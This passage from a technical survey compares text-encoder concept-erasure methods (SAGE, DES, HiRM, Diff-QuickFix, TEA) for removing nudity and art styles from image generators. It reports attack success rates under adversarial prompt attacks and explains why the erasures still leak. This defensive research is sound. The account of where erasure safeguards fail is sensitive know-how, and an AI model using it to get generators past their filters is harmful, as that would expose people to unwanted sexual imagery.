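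The second measure is whether each prompt still has the same neighbours. Let Nᵢ be the K prompts most similar to prompt i in the original encoder, and Nᵢ′ the K most similar in the erased one. The neighbour overlap, also called the Jaccard score, is

Jᵢ = |Nᵢ ∩ Nᵢ′| / |Nᵢ ∪ Nᵢ′|.

With K = 5, a prompt that keeps three of its five neighbours scores 3/7, or 0.43, because the two lists contain seven different prompts between them. A prompt that keeps four scores 4/6, or 0.67.

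Either measure can change without the other. In the example with three vectors, squeezing them together reduces the spread but leaves each vector with the same neighbours. Shuffling the prompts among the same positions would change their neighbours but not the spread.

| Encoder | Spread ratio | Neighbour overlap | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.96 | 0.63 | 75.4 |
| DES | 0.80 | 0.52 | 71.6 |
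| AdvUnlearn | 0.71 | 0.50 | 63.1 |

Within DES, the question types that lost the most accuracy were also those whose prompts had contracted most. Food had the lowest spread ratio, 0.68. The drop in TIFA had a correlation of −0.86 with the spread ratio and −0.90 with neighbour overlap.

These strong correlations don't show that contraction causes the errors. TIFA has only eleven types of question, and food, whose values are extreme, could account for much of the correlation. The types also aren't independent, since one prompt can produce questions of several types. A third factor could also cause both effects. If training changes the embeddings of food prompts more than others, it could both reduce their spread and produce vectors that the frozen denoiser handles badly, even if the contraction itself were harmless.

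Comparing the encoders raises another doubt about neighbour overlap. DES and AdvUnlearn have nearly the same overlap, at 0.52 and 0.50, but AdvUnlearn's TIFA score is 8.5 points lower, so neighbour overlap reflects little of what makes AdvUnlearn worse.

### Why keeping each prompt in place is not enough

DES, Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP are all designed to protect harmless prompts with a loss that compares each prompt's new embedding with its original one. If this loss were zero for every harmless prompt, the relations between those prompts would be preserved. The loss never reaches zero, because training also changes the same weights to move the embeddings of unsafe prompts.

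Suppose that the embeddings of "two golden retrievers" and "three golden retrievers" are 10 degrees apart. If training moves each of them 5 degrees towards the other, they coincide, and the denoiser gets the same input for two dogs as for three. The cosine loss for each prompt is only 1 − cos 5°, or about 0.004. The loss would be the same if both embeddings moved 5 degrees in the same direction, which would leave the angle between them unchanged.

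The loss treats these two cases alike, although only one of them removes a distinction. Prompts about dogs and cars are much further apart, so a few degrees hardly affect the distinction between them. Distinctions of number, colour and material are at greater risk, because prompts that differ only in these often lie close together.

AdvUnlearn compares the denoiser's outputs instead of the embeddings, but it also checks each prompt separately, and its loss has no term for the distance between two prompts.

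### SAGE's two additional losses

SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization) keeps the losses of DES and adds one for each of the two measures. The first penalizes contraction:

L_spread = max(0, S − S′),

where S is the spread of a batch of harmless prompts in the original encoder and S′ is their spread in the encoder being trained. The loss is zero if the spread stays the same or grows. A version that also penalized growth gave a higher ASR (2.4% instead of 1.1%) and a lower CLIP score (25.9 instead of 26.4).

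The second loss preserves the relations between neighbours. For each prompt, SAGE finds the 15 most similar prompts in the original encoder. It then collects the cosine similarities of all these pairs, once from the original encoder and once from the new one. After standardizing both lists to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, it computes

L_local = 1 − (1/P) Σ c(i, j) · c′(i, j),

where P is the number of pairs, and c(i, j) and c′(i, j) are the standardized similarities of prompts i and j in the original and new encoders. The average of such products is the correlation coefficient, so the loss is small when pairs that were more alike than others remain so.

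In this form, the loss partly undoes the erasure. Harmless prompts are somewhat similar to "nudity" in the original encoder, so restoring their relations can also restore some of the nudity. SAGE therefore adds the original embedding of "nudity" to each new embedding before computing c′. Removing this step raised the average ASR in a smaller test from 1.1% to 4.3%, and the ASR on Ring-A-Bell from 2.8% to 14.0%.

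Yousaf and colleagues added the two losses to DES separately and together:

| Training | Average ASR | TIFA | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1.0% | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.23 |
| with the spread loss | 1.1% | 74.5 | 26.2 | 15.74 |
| with the local loss | 1.7% | 76.0 | 26.2 | 15.99 |
| with both (SAGE) | 1.2% | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.93 |

This is better evidence than the correlations because the team changed the training and measured the effect. Either loss restores most of the performance that DES had taken away, and the full method scores within a point of the original model's 76.3 with almost the same ASR as DES. On food, SAGE scores 83.5 and the original 84.1.

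The experiment gives less support to the idea that spread itself is what matters. The local loss alone scores 0.6 points higher on TIFA than the local and spread losses together. With one picture per prompt, a difference this small could be chance, but it gives no sign that the spread loss improves accuracy once the local loss is in place. The spread loss's benefit in the full method is a slightly lower ASR.

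A gentler version of DES would have been a useful comparison. Ahn and Jung found that raising the weight of L_safe from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the CLIP score from 25.52 to 26.11 and the ASR from 0.52% to 1.98%. That setting might recover part of the TIFA score without a new loss term. SAGE has a better combination of CLIP score and ASR, but without a TIFA score for gentler DES, we can't say how much of SAGE's TIFA gain comes from preserving relations.

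SAGE's low ASR may also depend on a lucky choice of the number of neighbours. The average ASR was 3.8% with 5 neighbours, 1.1% with 15, 3.3% with 20, 3.2% with 25, 1.4% with 50 and 4.1% with 75. These numbers follow no clear pattern, which suggests that results vary a good deal from run to run. The team also compared the settings on a sample of the prompts used for the main tests, so the reported ASR may be somewhat too low.

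The method performed worse in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder. TIFA fell 3.4 points, from 79.1 to 75.7, compared with a drop of 0.9 points in version 1.4. The food score fell 6.5 points, and the average ASR was 12.2%.

### Conflicting scores for Safe-CLIP

Published tests disagree sharply about how much Safe-CLIP harms ordinary pictures. In the TEA paper, Farashah and colleagues report that Safe-CLIP's CLIP score is almost as high as the original model's, and Ahn and Jung report similar results. Yousaf and colleagues, however, report the largest drop of any method. All three teams used COCO captions, and the percentages below give the change from the original model.

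| Encoder | TEA paper (v1.4) | DES paper (v1.5) | SAGE paper (v1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.45 | 26.46 | 26.5 |
| DES | 30.48 (−3.1%) | 25.52 (−3.6%) | 25.5 (−3.8%) |
| AdvUnlearn | 29.17 (−7.2%) | 23.82 (−10.0%) | 23.9 (−9.8%) |
| Safe-CLIP | 31.10 (−1.1%) | 25.73 (−2.8%) | 22.3 (−15.8%) |

The TEA scores are higher throughout, probably because that team computed them with a different CLIP model. It also used 5,000 captions, while the other two teams used 10,000. But neither difference can explain the conflict, since the three tests roughly agree about DES and AdvUnlearn. The version of Stable Diffusion can't explain it either, because 1.4 and 1.5 use the same text encoder.

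Safe-CLIP's FID also differs between the two papers. It was 10.34 in the TEA paper, better than that of DES or AdvUnlearn, and 33.40 in the SAGE paper, worse than both.

The most likely explanation is that the teams tested different encoders under the name Safe-CLIP. The SafeR-CLIP paper retrained Safe-CLIP with its own settings, and Yousaf and colleagues followed the setup it describes. The retrained Safe-CLIP scored about the same as SafeR-CLIP in that paper too, whereas the Safe-CLIP paper found its own encoder clearly better.

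The SAGE paper contains both results. One table gives Safe-CLIP a CLIP score of 22.3 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and an appendix gives it 25.73 in version 1.5, the same score as in Ahn and Jung's paper.

So the TIFA score of 60.1 probably belongs to a retrained Safe-CLIP, and the encoder that Poppi and colleagues released could score much higher. It's still unclear which training setting caused the damage. The low score for SafeR-CLIP is more credible, because two separate teams found that it harms ordinary pictures. This doubt doesn't apply to the scores for DES and AdvUnlearn.

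### Harmless prompts close to unsafe ones

The prompts in COCO, TIFA and GenEval mostly describe everyday things. Some harmless prompts, such as those about medical emergencies, combat sports or historical wars, are much closer to what a developer wants to erase. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, studied such prompts in an unmodified text encoder. They used seven categories of unsafe content, including sexual content, violence and self-harm, with 30 terms for each.

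They first trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe terms from ordinary harmless ones. It flagged 94.5% of the unsafe terms that weren't in its training data. It also flagged 27.0% of the harmless terms from sensitive subjects such as medicine and history, compared with 3.4% of other harmless terms.

They then removed the unsafe directions from the embeddings. If the columns of U are k perpendicular unit vectors that capture most of the unsafe terms, this changes an embedding x to

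x − U Uᵀ x,

which they scaled back to length 1. The unsafe terms changed most, as intended. Harmless terms from sensitive subjects changed next, losing more of their nearest neighbours than other harmless terms did. Removing more directions made this worse and began to affect ordinary terms as well.

Removing only a few directions doesn't solve the problem, because unsafe terms don't share a small set of directions. Effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors uses, was about 22 for each category of unsafe terms and about 187 for all seven together. The seven categories had no more in common with each other than unrelated harmless categories did.

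Park and colleagues removed directions from a frozen encoder, whereas DES and SAGE retrain the encoder with losses that protect harmless prompts. The frozen-encoder results therefore don't measure the damage from DES or SAGE, but they do suggest which prompts to check for it. One would expect damage to prompts like Ahn and Jung's shirtless man making lunch.

This may only appear to conflict with Ahn and Jung's finding that the COCO captions closest to "nudity" lost no more than the most distant ones. Their closest group is a quarter of COCO, and most of its captions probably have little to do with nudity. Prompts about swimmers, breastfeeding mothers, life-drawing classes and medical examinations would be a better test of how erasing nudity affects related prompts.

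Erasing several kinds of content at once does more harm to unrelated prompts, as one would expect if those kinds share few directions. When Ahn and Jung extended DES from nudity to violence, hate and other categories, the CLIP score fell from 25.52 to 24.90 and FID rose from 15.44 to 19.10. SAGE's CLIP score is 26.4 when it erases only nudity and 24.9 when it erases the wider set, barely above the 24.7 that Yousaf and colleagues measured for DES. SAGE's extra losses thus preserve much less when there is more to erase. Erasing a narrow concept does little harm even without those losses. DES, for example, kept a CLIP score of 26.08 after erasing Van Gogh's style.

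Park and colleagues propose a different remedy, CALM, which leaves the encoder unchanged. It compares each prompt with matched pairs of unsafe and harmless terms and corrects the embedding only if the prompt is closer to the unsafe side. For the prompts it corrects, CALM also adjusts the denoising steps, which takes extra computation each time. An erased encoder adds no computation, but it applies its changed weights to every prompt, and how well the model still handles a harmless prompt depends on how closely that prompt resembles the ones that training protected.

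## HiRM: changing only the first block of the encoder

AdvUnlearn, DES and SAGE all train on harmless prompts to preserve the model's behavior on them. HiRM (High-Level Representation Misdirection), which Lee and colleagues published in 2026, uses none. It changes only the first of the encoder's twelve blocks, about 7 million of 123 million weights, but computes its loss in the last block. The method grew out of Diff-QuickFix, which changes even fewer weights.

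### Diff-QuickFix: replacing one matrix

Basu and colleagues had traced visual attributes to the encoder's first self-attention layer. Within that layer, only the last token of the concept's name mattered, such as "Gogh" in "a house in the style of Van Gogh". Because CLIP's attention is causal, this is the first position that can attend to the whole name.

The layer has four weight matrices. Three of them produce the queries, keys and values, and the fourth, W_out, transforms the result of the attention step before passing it on. Diff-QuickFix replaces only W_out, which has about 0.6 million weights. Suppose the goal is to turn "Van Gogh" into "painting". Let k be the vector that enters W_out at the last token of "Van Gogh", and let v be the vector that leaves the original matrix W₀ for "painting". With one such pair for each caption to be changed, the new matrix W minimizes

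Σᵢ ‖W kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ ‖W − W₀‖².

The first term sends each concept to its replacement, and the second keeps W close to the original. The problem has an exact solution, with I as the identity matrix:

W = (λ W₀ + Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ)(λ I + Σᵢ kᵢ kᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

Computing it takes less than a second and requires no training images.

For a single pair, the solution also shows what happens to every other word. If q is the vector that enters W_out for some other word, the output changes by

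(W − W₀) q = (v − W₀ k) · (kᵀq) / (λ + ‖k‖²).

The output for every word therefore moves along the line from "Van Gogh" to "painting", by a distance that depends on how much q overlaps with k, so the output for a word with little overlap barely changes. This fits Basu and colleagues' observation that Monet's style remained after Van Gogh's was removed.

HiRM also removed ten styles or objects in one edit and, in another test, the styles of 50 artists. It can also replace outdated facts. After an edit to change the US president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the pictures' CLIP score with the new fact rose from 0.22 to 0.29, and their score with the old fact fell from 0.28 to 0.23. The same edit in any of the other eleven self-attention layers had no useful effect.

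### Where the edit fails

Diff-QuickFix depends on CLIP's causal attention. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), a follow-up by Basu's group, reports that closed-form edits made DeepFloyd, which uses a T5 encoder, produce meaningless pictures. The paper suggests that T5's bidirectional attention is the reason. In the caption about the house, T5 also passes information from "Gogh" back to "house", so an edit aimed at one token misses part of the style. HiRM doesn't get around this limit, since it trains only CLIP encoders, even for use in Flux.

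Nudity is hard to erase even in CLIP. Lee and colleagues applied Diff-QuickFix to a list of nudity-related terms and tested it on 931 of the I2P prompts. The model still drew nudity for 7.09% of them, and its CLIP score on harmless captions fell from 0.310 to 0.273, so unrelated pictures matched their captions less well.

In their conference slides, Lee and colleagues attribute this to nudity being more abstract than a style or an object. The list of terms used in the formula may be a more concrete reason. Each term adds a pair to the sum, and the list included "bare" and "exposed", which also occur in captions about bare trees and exposed brick. A prompt that suggests nudity in words that aren't on the list may hardly be affected.

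A stronger edit of the first block did more damage. Lee and colleagues trained the block to output random vectors for nudity terms. Only 0.75% of the I2P pictures then showed nudity, but the CLIP score fell to 0.187, meaning the pictures had largely stopped matching their captions.

### HiRM's two losses

HiRM's training prompt is just the concept's name, such as "Van Gogh". For nudity, it is a single line of nine terms, including "naked", "topless" and "buttocks". The prompt passes through all twelve blocks, and the loss compares the output vectors of the last block's self-attention layer with a target. The gradient passes back through the eleven later blocks, which stay frozen, and updates only the first block's weights.

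Let hₜ be the vector at position t in the last block, and T the number of positions. In the random version, HiRM-R, the loss is

L_R = (1/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − c rₜ‖²,

where rₜ is a random vector of length 1 and c is 500. The target has no meaning, so the developer doesn't have to choose a replacement for the concept.

The exact value of c makes little difference. With values from 300 to 700, between 1.18% and 2.47% of the I2P pictures showed nudity, and changing only the random seed gave a similar spread, from 2.04% to 3.33%. Perhaps training ends long before hₜ reaches the target's length, so only the target's direction matters.

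The semantic version, HiRM-S, uses a meaningful target:

L_S = (1/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − c sₜ‖², with c = 1.

Here sₜ is the last block's vector for a replacement concept, ideally a broader category that contains the erased one. "Van Gogh" would become "painting", as in Diff-QuickFix. However, in their main tests, Lee and colleagues used "An image in photo style" as a target for styles and "Elephant" for objects. "Elephant" isn't a broader category that contains towers or sandwiches, so the object tests show that a fixed replacement works but give less evidence about the value of a related one.

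Nudity has no obvious replacement word, so the team constructed a target using the method behind the Ring-A-Bell attack. That attack estimates a nudity vector n by comparing concept prompts with matched anchor prompts:

n = average of [ h(concept prompt) − h(anchor prompt) ].

HiRM-S subtracts this vector from the representation of a prompt with nudity:

s = h(nudity prompt) − n.

The result should keep the rest of the prompt's meaning. DES also subtracts a nudity direction, but from an unrelated safe prompt, so it discards the rest of the original prompt.

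The same construction also works for concepts that have names. Lee and colleagues tried it on five styles, using template sentences written by GPT-5, and it erased all five completely. Naming a replacement had erased four completely and Van Gogh's style in 95% of pictures. The two versions preserved other content about equally well, except when the erased style was Bricks. In that case, accuracy on the other styles was 89.4% with the templates and 94.6% with a named replacement.

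Both losses give every token position in the prompt equal weight. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this may suppress information unrelated to the concept, and suggest giving some tokens more weight than others.

### Why the loss sits in the last block

Lee and colleagues build on Toker and colleagues' finding that a coherent representation of a prompt appears only in the encoder's last few layers. Earlier layers hold something closer to a bag of separate concepts, made of simple features that many prompts share.

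If the loss trains the first block's output to be random, training has to disrupt those shared features, and other prompts lose them too. A loss in the last block acts on the first block only through the frozen blocks between them, so its gradient favours changes that alter how those blocks assemble the concept. It puts little pressure on features that contribute little to the concept's final meaning.

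To test where the target should go, Lee and colleagues trained the first block with random targets at different depths, placing each target at the output of a block's self-attention layer or its feed-forward network. The table gives the share of nude pictures on the 931 I2P prompts and the CLIP score on 1,000 harmless captions. The original model's CLIP score was 0.310.

| Block with the target | Nudity, attention target | CLIP score | Nudity, feed-forward target | CLIP score |
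|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tested | not tested | 0.75% | 0.187 |
| 2 | 3.65% | 0.258 | 0.32% | 0.187 |
| 3 | 1.72% | 0.272 | 0.86% | 0.180 |
| 4 | 3.76% | 0.275 | 2.26% | 0.228 |
| 10 | 4.40% | 0.301 | 11.60% | 0.300 |
| 11 | 3.54% | 0.295 | 4.83% | 0.296 |
| 12 | 2.47% | 0.301 | 13.10% | 0.300 |

All six late targets preserve the CLIP score far better than any early one. For example, the attention target in block 12 and the feed-forward target in block 4 leave about the same amount of nudity (2.47% and 2.26%), but their CLIP scores are 0.301 and 0.228.

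The target's depth doesn't fully explain the results, however. In block 12, moving the target from the attention layer to the feed-forward network raises the share of nude pictures from 2.47% to 13.10%, and it isn't clear why. Training may also have run too long for the early targets, since a block can change its own output quickly and may need less training for a near target than for a distant one. Shorter runs with the early targets would have shown how much of their damage was avoidable.

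Lee and colleagues also compared the 50 most active neurons before and after HiRM erased Van Gogh's style. For "Van Gogh", the overlap was 0.09 in the first block and 0.14 in the last, so only about 8 and 12 of the 50 neurons stayed the same. The overlap stayed high for the other 50 styles. The edit is therefore selective, even in the block where the weights change, though the team did not measure this for an encoder trained with an early target.

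### Styles and objects

The main test for styles and objects was *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a benchmark with pictures of 20 kinds of object in 51 styles. Its developers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures and trained a classifier to recognize each style and object. After an erasure, the classifier checks three things:

- Erasure is the share of pictures for the erased concept that the classifier does not assign to it.
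- In-domain retention is the accuracy on other concepts of the same type, such as Monet's style after the erasure of Van Gogh's.
- Cross-domain retention is the accuracy on the other type, such as dogs and towers after the erasure of a style.

Higher is better for all three. These are the results in percent, rounded to whole numbers:

| Method | Styles: erasure | in-domain | cross-domain | Objects: erasure | in-domain | cross-domain |
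|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 99 | 81 | 94 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| SalUn | 86 | 90 | 95 | 87 | 96 | 100 |
| MACE | 55 | 90 | 99 | 68 | 99 | 97 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 96 | 94 | 97 | 94 | 98 | 96 |
| HiRM-R | 96 | 89 | 98 | 93 | 98 | 93 |
| HiRM-S | 96 | 93 | 98 | 96 | 98 | 97 |

The methods that edit the encoder erase strongly and keep nearly everything else, while each denoiser method in the table does badly on at least one measure. ESD, for example, loses more than half of the styles when it erases an object.

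HiRM hardly improves on Diff-QuickFix here. Averaged over the three scores, HiRM-S is slightly behind for styles (95.54 against 95.81) and slightly ahead for objects (96.94 against 96.19), and HiRM-R is behind for both. Lee and colleagues point to small flaws in Diff-QuickFix's pictures that the scores don't reflect, but they base this on a few examples.

The benchmark probably suits both methods. Every prompt follows the pattern "A [object] image in [style] style", so the concept always appears under its own name. The generator also learned many of the style names, such as "Warm Smear" and "Magic Cube", from the benchmark's own pictures, so these styles have few synonyms or indirect descriptions that an edit could miss.

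HiRM's main advantage over the denoiser methods is its cost:

| Method | Training time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 7,372 seconds | 16.30 GB |
| SalUn | 610 seconds | 19.90 GB |
| MACE | 175 seconds | 10.66 GB |
| HiRM | 1.2 seconds | 1.60 GB |

(The slides give 1.6 seconds, possibly because of a mix-up with the memory figure.) Like DES, HiRM never runs the denoiser during training. It is faster still because it repeats one short prompt up to 50 times, whereas DES trains on thousands of prompts.

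Erasing several concepts at once is harder. Lee and colleagues trained a separate low-rank adapter for each of six styles and averaged the six. The combined encoder erased 88.33% of the target styles, but accuracy on the remaining styles was only 65.56%. They attribute this to the simple averaging and expect better merging methods to help. Erasing several concepts is easier with Diff-QuickFix because its formula solves for all the pairs together.

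### Nudity

HiRM is clearly better than its predecessor at erasing nudity. The next table gives the ASR on four sets of prompts and the CLIP score on 10,000 harmless captions. The two Ring-A-Bell columns are for the shortest and longest prompts.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell, short | Ring-A-Bell, long | MMA | UnlearnDiffAtk | I2P | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.79% | 89.47% | 67.90% | 78.17% | 17.80% | 0.315 |
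| Diff-QuickFix | 6.32% | 5.26% | 21.20% | 53.52% | 2.02% | 0.289 |
| SalUn | 0.00% | 2.11% | 0.90% | 9.80% | 0.57% | 0.293 |
| HiRM-R | 0.00% | 0.00% | 8.00% | 22.54% | 0.96% | 0.304 |
| HiRM-S | 1.05% | 0.00% | 3.30% | 19.01% | 0.66% | 0.306 |

On Ring-A-Bell, HiRM's ASR is at most 2.11%, which HiRM-R reaches on medium-length prompts. Judging by the percentages, each set appears to have 95 prompts, so 2.11% is two pictures. HiRM-S's target comes from the same construction as the attack, but the result doesn't depend on that overlap, since HiRM-R does equally well with random targets.

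UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeds about a fifth of the time, and the two versions of HiRM differ by only five of its 142 prompts. The gap is larger on MMA, at 47 of 1,000 prompts, and HiRM-S also has the better CLIP score. A target with some meaning therefore seems better for erasing nudity.

SalUn resists attacks better than HiRM but harms ordinary pictures more. EraseDiff, which also trains the denoiser, roughly matches HiRM-S, with an ASR of 18.31% under UnlearnDiffAtk and a CLIP score of 0.307. It is weak on UnlearnCanvas, where its cross-domain retention falls to 48% after it erases an object. Its FID of 8.38 is far better than the very poor one Zhang and colleagues measured, so the two teams probably ran it with very different settings.

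HiRM also scored better on the language model's safety grades. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, HiRM-R averaged 4.88 out of 5, compared with 4.85 for SalUn, 4.54 for Diff-QuickFix and 1.18 for the original model.

### Is one block enough for nudity?

Zhang and colleagues found that training only the first block was enough for AdvUnlearn to erase styles and objects, but left nudity too vulnerable to attack. HiRM's results agree on styles and objects but seem to disagree on nudity. HiRM-S trains only one block and has an ASR of 19.01% under UnlearnDiffAtk, while AdvUnlearn reached 21.13% with more of the encoder trained.

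These two figures are not strictly comparable, because the attack also succeeded more often against the unedited model in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Still, HiRM did far better than one would expect from the earlier finding.

A likely explanation for the difference is what each loss requires. AdvUnlearn has to find embeddings that reverse the denoiser's response to nudity while preserving its response to the retain set, and seven million weights may be too few for both. HiRM only has to move one short prompt's representation, with no retain term limiting that change. The position of the loss can't explain the difference, because AdvUnlearn's one-block version also changes weights at the start of the encoder and computes its loss after all twelve blocks, from the denoiser's noise estimates.

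Zhang and colleagues' finding therefore seems to hold for AdvUnlearn's training method, and perhaps for Diff-QuickFix, whose ASR of 53.52% fits it well, but it doesn't hold for every edit of the first block.

HiRM is still clearly vulnerable to attackers who can optimize prompts for the erased model. The eleven frozen blocks might be responsible, but AdvUnlearn trains more blocks and has a similar weakness, so training more of them may not help. Lee and colleagues trained only the first block in all their runs, and testing HiRM with more trainable blocks would help settle the question.

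## TEA: making concept prompts indistinguishable from safe ones

Safe-CLIP, DES and HiRM compute a target for the concept's embedding before training starts, whereas TEA (Text Encoder Alignment) trains the encoder against a discriminator. Farashah and colleagues train this small extra network to tell the token vectors of concept prompts from those of safe prompts, and they train the encoder to make the two sets hard for it to tell apart. If no classifier of any kind could distinguish the two sets of embeddings, the frozen denoiser couldn't either, and it would draw the concept equally often for both.

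The idea comes from domain adaptation, the problem of making a model trained on one kind of data work on another. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, wanted a classifier trained on labelled reviews of one type of product to work on unlabelled reviews of other types. They trained the network's internal features to predict whether a review was positive without revealing the type of product. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training*, used the same approach to make a trained model forget chosen data.

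*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest precedent for TEA. It trains a language model to make toxic continuations of a prompt look like harmless ones to a discriminator, which takes one token vector at a time as input. TEA applies a very similar discriminator to a text encoder.

### Fifty concept prompts and their anchors

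For nudity, GPT-5.3 Instant wrote 50 short concept prompts and five anchor prompts for each, for a total of 250 pairs. One concept prompt is "woman without clothes near window", and its anchors include "woman standing by the window in a long dress" and "cozy scene of woman wrapped in a blanket". Erasing an artist's style used 20 concept prompts, again with five anchors each.

Some pairs match only loosely. For example, a prompt about a nude woman standing in a lake is paired with an anchor about an explorer in hiking clothes beside the water. Loose matches matter less here than in Safe-CLIP, because TEA's losses compare the whole set of concept vectors with the whole set of anchor vectors, not each concept prompt with its own anchor. The pairing only ensures that both sets describe similar scenes. If all the concept prompts were set outdoors and all the anchors indoors, the discriminator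 could use the setting to tell them apart, and the encoder would learn to hide the setting as well as the nudity.

However, none of the losses maps a particular prompt to its own safe version. The prompt about the woman at the window could be encoded close to one about a dancer in a leotard and fool the discriminator just as well.

### The discriminator and the three losses

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the discriminator takes a token vector h of 768 numbers, reduces it to 384, and outputs D(h), its estimate of the probability that h came from a concept prompt. It has about 300,000 weights, compared with 123 million in the encoder. Its loss is

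L_D = − mean[ log D(h) ] over concept tokens − mean[ log(1 − D(h)) ] over anchor tokens.

This loss is low when D is close to 1 for concept tokens and close to 0 for anchor tokens. A discriminator that cannot distinguish them outputs 0.5 for every token, and its loss is 2 log 2, or about 1.39.

The encoder's adversarial loss uses only the concept tokens:

L_adv = − mean[ log(1 − D(h)) ] over concept tokens.

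A token contributes 2.30 to the loss if the discriminator assigns a 90% probability that it came from a concept prompt, and 0.69 if that probability is 50%. The encoder therefore learns to produce vectors that the discriminator classifies as anchor vectors.

With L_adv alone, the encoder could succeed by giving every prompt the same embedding, or by moving the anchors towards the concept. A preservation loss prevents this by keeping each anchor token close to its vector in the original encoder. With τ′ for the encoder in training, τ for the original and pᵃ for an anchor prompt,

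L_pres = mean[ 1 − cos( τ′(pᵃ)ₜ, τ(pᵃ)ₜ ) ] over anchor tokens t.

The encoder minimizes 0.5 · L_adv + 1.0 · L_pres. Each step first updates the discriminator with the encoder fixed, then the encoder with the discriminator fixed. Training goes through the pairs twice in batches of 32, for about 16 updates. Every part of the encoder can change except the lookup table that supplies each token's starting vector.

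The anchors are also TEA's only retain set. AdvUnlearn protects prompts about ordinary objects, whereas nearly all of TEA's anchors for nudity describe clothed women. Prompts about buses or kitchens therefore have no direct protection, and they probably stay intact largely because TEA makes few updates.

### A bound on how often the concept appears

Farashah and colleagues justify the design with an inequality. Let R_c be the chance that the retrained model draws the concept for a random concept prompt, and R_s the chance that it does so for a random safe prompt. Then

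R_c ≤ R_s + ½ d,

where d, called the H-divergence, measures how well the best classifier η in some set H separates the two kinds of embedding:

d = 2 · max over η in H of | Pr(η flags a concept embedding) − Pr(η flags a safe embedding) |.

The divergence ranges from 0, when no classifier in H beats chance, to 2, when one separates the embeddings perfectly. If safe prompts yield the concept 1% of the time and the divergence is 0.1, concept prompts yield it at most 1% + 5% = 6% of the time.

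To prove the bound, suppose first that h(z), the chance that the frozen denoiser draws the concept from embedding z, is always 0 or 1. Then h is a classifier that flags a share R_c of the concept embeddings and a share R_s of the safe ones. If h belongs to H, the gap between these shares is at most the largest gap that any classifier in H achieves, which is d/2. So R_c − R_s ≤ d/2.

In a real generator, h(z) can lie between 0 and 1 because the starting noise is random. The argument still holds if H contains the function h that results from each choice of noise. With the noise fixed, h takes only the values 0 and 1, so the inequality applies, and averaging over the noise preserves it.

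The theorem that Ganin and colleagues relied on also includes terms that grow when the sample is small, and another that is large when no single classifier does well on both domains. TEA's bound can omit these terms because h is fixed in advance rather than learned, and because R_c, R_s and d are defined over the full distributions of prompts rather than a sample. Finding the value of d in practice still requires estimating it from a sample.

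### Why the bound is not a guarantee against attackers

R_c is an average over one distribution of concept prompts. A bound of 6% would still allow six prompts in a hundred to produce nudity every time, and an attacker who can search for prompts needs to find only one of them. Many adversarial prompts also contain odd strings of tokens that GPT-5.3 would be very unlikely to write, so they fall outside the distribution. TEA's low ASR on such prompts is an experimental result that doesn't follow from the bound.

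The other difficulty is that the set H has to contain h. Evaluating h means running the denoiser for dozens of steps, decoding the picture and checking it for nudity. TEA's discriminator has two layers and processes one token vector at a time, so even if it can't tell concept prompts from safe ones, a function as complicated as h might.

A discriminator that looks at one token at a time can miss differences in how tokens are combined. Suppose each prompt has two tokens, and each token vector is either A or B. Concept prompts are always AA or BB, safe prompts are always AB or BA, and all four are equally common. Each vector is then equally likely to be A or B in both sets, so the discriminator can do no better than chance. But anything that reads both vectors, as the denoiser does, can separate the sets perfectly.

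Choosing a larger H doesn't solve this, because it can raise d but never lower it. If H is rich enough, its classifiers can separate any two sets of embeddings that have no point in common. For such sets, d is 2, and the bound allows the concept to appear every time.

An earlier experiment on text shows that an encoder can fool its discriminator and still leak the information it was trained to hide. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, which they inferred from dialect. The discriminator's accuracy fell to 49.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. In three similar tests, new classifiers reached between 57.3% and 63.1%, although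 the original discriminators had stayed near chance. Using larger discriminators, or several at once, reduced the leak but did not eliminate it.

An accuracy of 56.0% corresponds to a gap of 12 percentage points between the two sets in the bound, since the gap is twice the accuracy minus 1. If TEA had a similar leak, the bound couldn't rule out nudity for 12% of concept prompts. The real rate of nudity could be much lower, because the denoiser may not respond to whatever trace the classifier has found.

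### Changing the tokens, anchors and weights

The bound explains the purpose of the losses, but the evidence for their details comes from experiments. Farashah and colleagues retrained TEA for Stable Diffusion 1.4, changing one or two settings at a time. The first four numeric columns show the ASR on adversarial prompts, and the last shows the CLIP score on 1,000 COCO captions.

| Version | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average | CLIP score |
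|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 93.20% | 98.13% | 86.40% | 92.58% | 31.51 |
| TEA | 1.20% | 0.00% | 2.21% | 1.14% | 30.65 |
| Aligning only the concept words | 28.30% | 0.00% | 6.99% | 11.76% | 30.88 |
| Anchors made by deletion | 4.00% | 0.93% | 2.57% | 2.50% | 30.65 |
| Preservation weight doubled | 11.20% | 0.00% | 3.68% | 4.96% | 30.97 |
| Preservation weight halved, adversarial weight doubled | 0.50% | 0.00% | 0.74% | 0.41% | 30.01 |

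**Which tokens to align.** Concept and anchor prompts share many words, such as "woman" and "window", and the discriminator is trained to give the same word opposite labels in the two prompts. This makes sense because self-attention has already spread the concept to the vectors of later words, so those vectors differ between the prompts. To test whether aligning the shared words matters, the team marked the concept words in every training prompt by hand and applied the adversarial loss only to those. The average ASR rose from 1.14% to 11.76%, mostly because of MMA. This fits the idea that the frozen denoiser can pick up the concept from neighbouring vectors.

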